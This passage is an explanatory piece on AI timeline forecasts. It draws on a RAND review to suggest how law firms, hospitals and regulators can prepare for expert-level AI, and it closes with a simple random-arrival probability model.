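RAND's review reaches a similar conclusion. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as robust signals, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as weak ones. Suleyman's specific date is therefore a weak signal, although it is based on a robust one. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how often it has led to correct forecasts. Language models drafted most of the review,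 and the human researchers directed and checked the work.

The review recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for, as armies plan for wars they think unlikely. It separates measures that are useful whenever expert-level AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives at certain times, and suggests basing each policy on the evidence most relevant to it. Safety rules should respond to what an AI system can do, even before its release. Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs, but governments have to prepare it in advance because expanding unemployment insurance takes years of legislation.

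A law firm can start by giving each new AI model the files from closed cases and asking partners to grade the results without knowing who did the work. After a year it would know which of the firm's tasks AI does well, how fast it is improving, and which mistakes it makes. The firm can sign short contracts for AI software, since a better product may appear within months. It can also decide now which errors would be so serious that a lawyer must always check for them.

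A hospital can run AI alongside its doctors, record where they disagree, and follow the patients to learn which was right. This takes years for some diseases, which is a reason to start before AI is good enough to work alone. The hospital can also combine records it now stores separately, which would help its doctors even if AI stopped improving. The shortage of radiologists is a reason to keep training specialists despite forecasts of expert-level AI.

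**A regulator** can publish the standard that AI must meet before it may practise without supervision, including the highest acceptable rate of serious errors and the number of cases needed to show that AI stays within it. The standard applies whether a company meets it in 2027 or 2040. The regulator needs access to new models before their release and staff who can test them, and it can arrange both without deciding whether Suleyman's deadline is realistic.

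All three can also agree in advance on results that would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against committing to a fixed response to such thresholds, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically. A sensible compromise is to hold a meeting when a threshold is passed, with a set agenda and participants who have the power to change the plan.

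A breakthrough could come soon even if nobody can predict its date, and the worst mistake would be to conclude that it must be far away. In the random-arrival model, breakthroughs are completely unpredictable. If they come once every five years on average, the chance of the first one arriving is 18% in the coming year, 15% in the year after and only 3% in the tenth year, because by then it has probably already happened. In this model, the next 12 months are therefore always the most likely single year for the breakthrough, even though there is an 82% chance that it takes longer.
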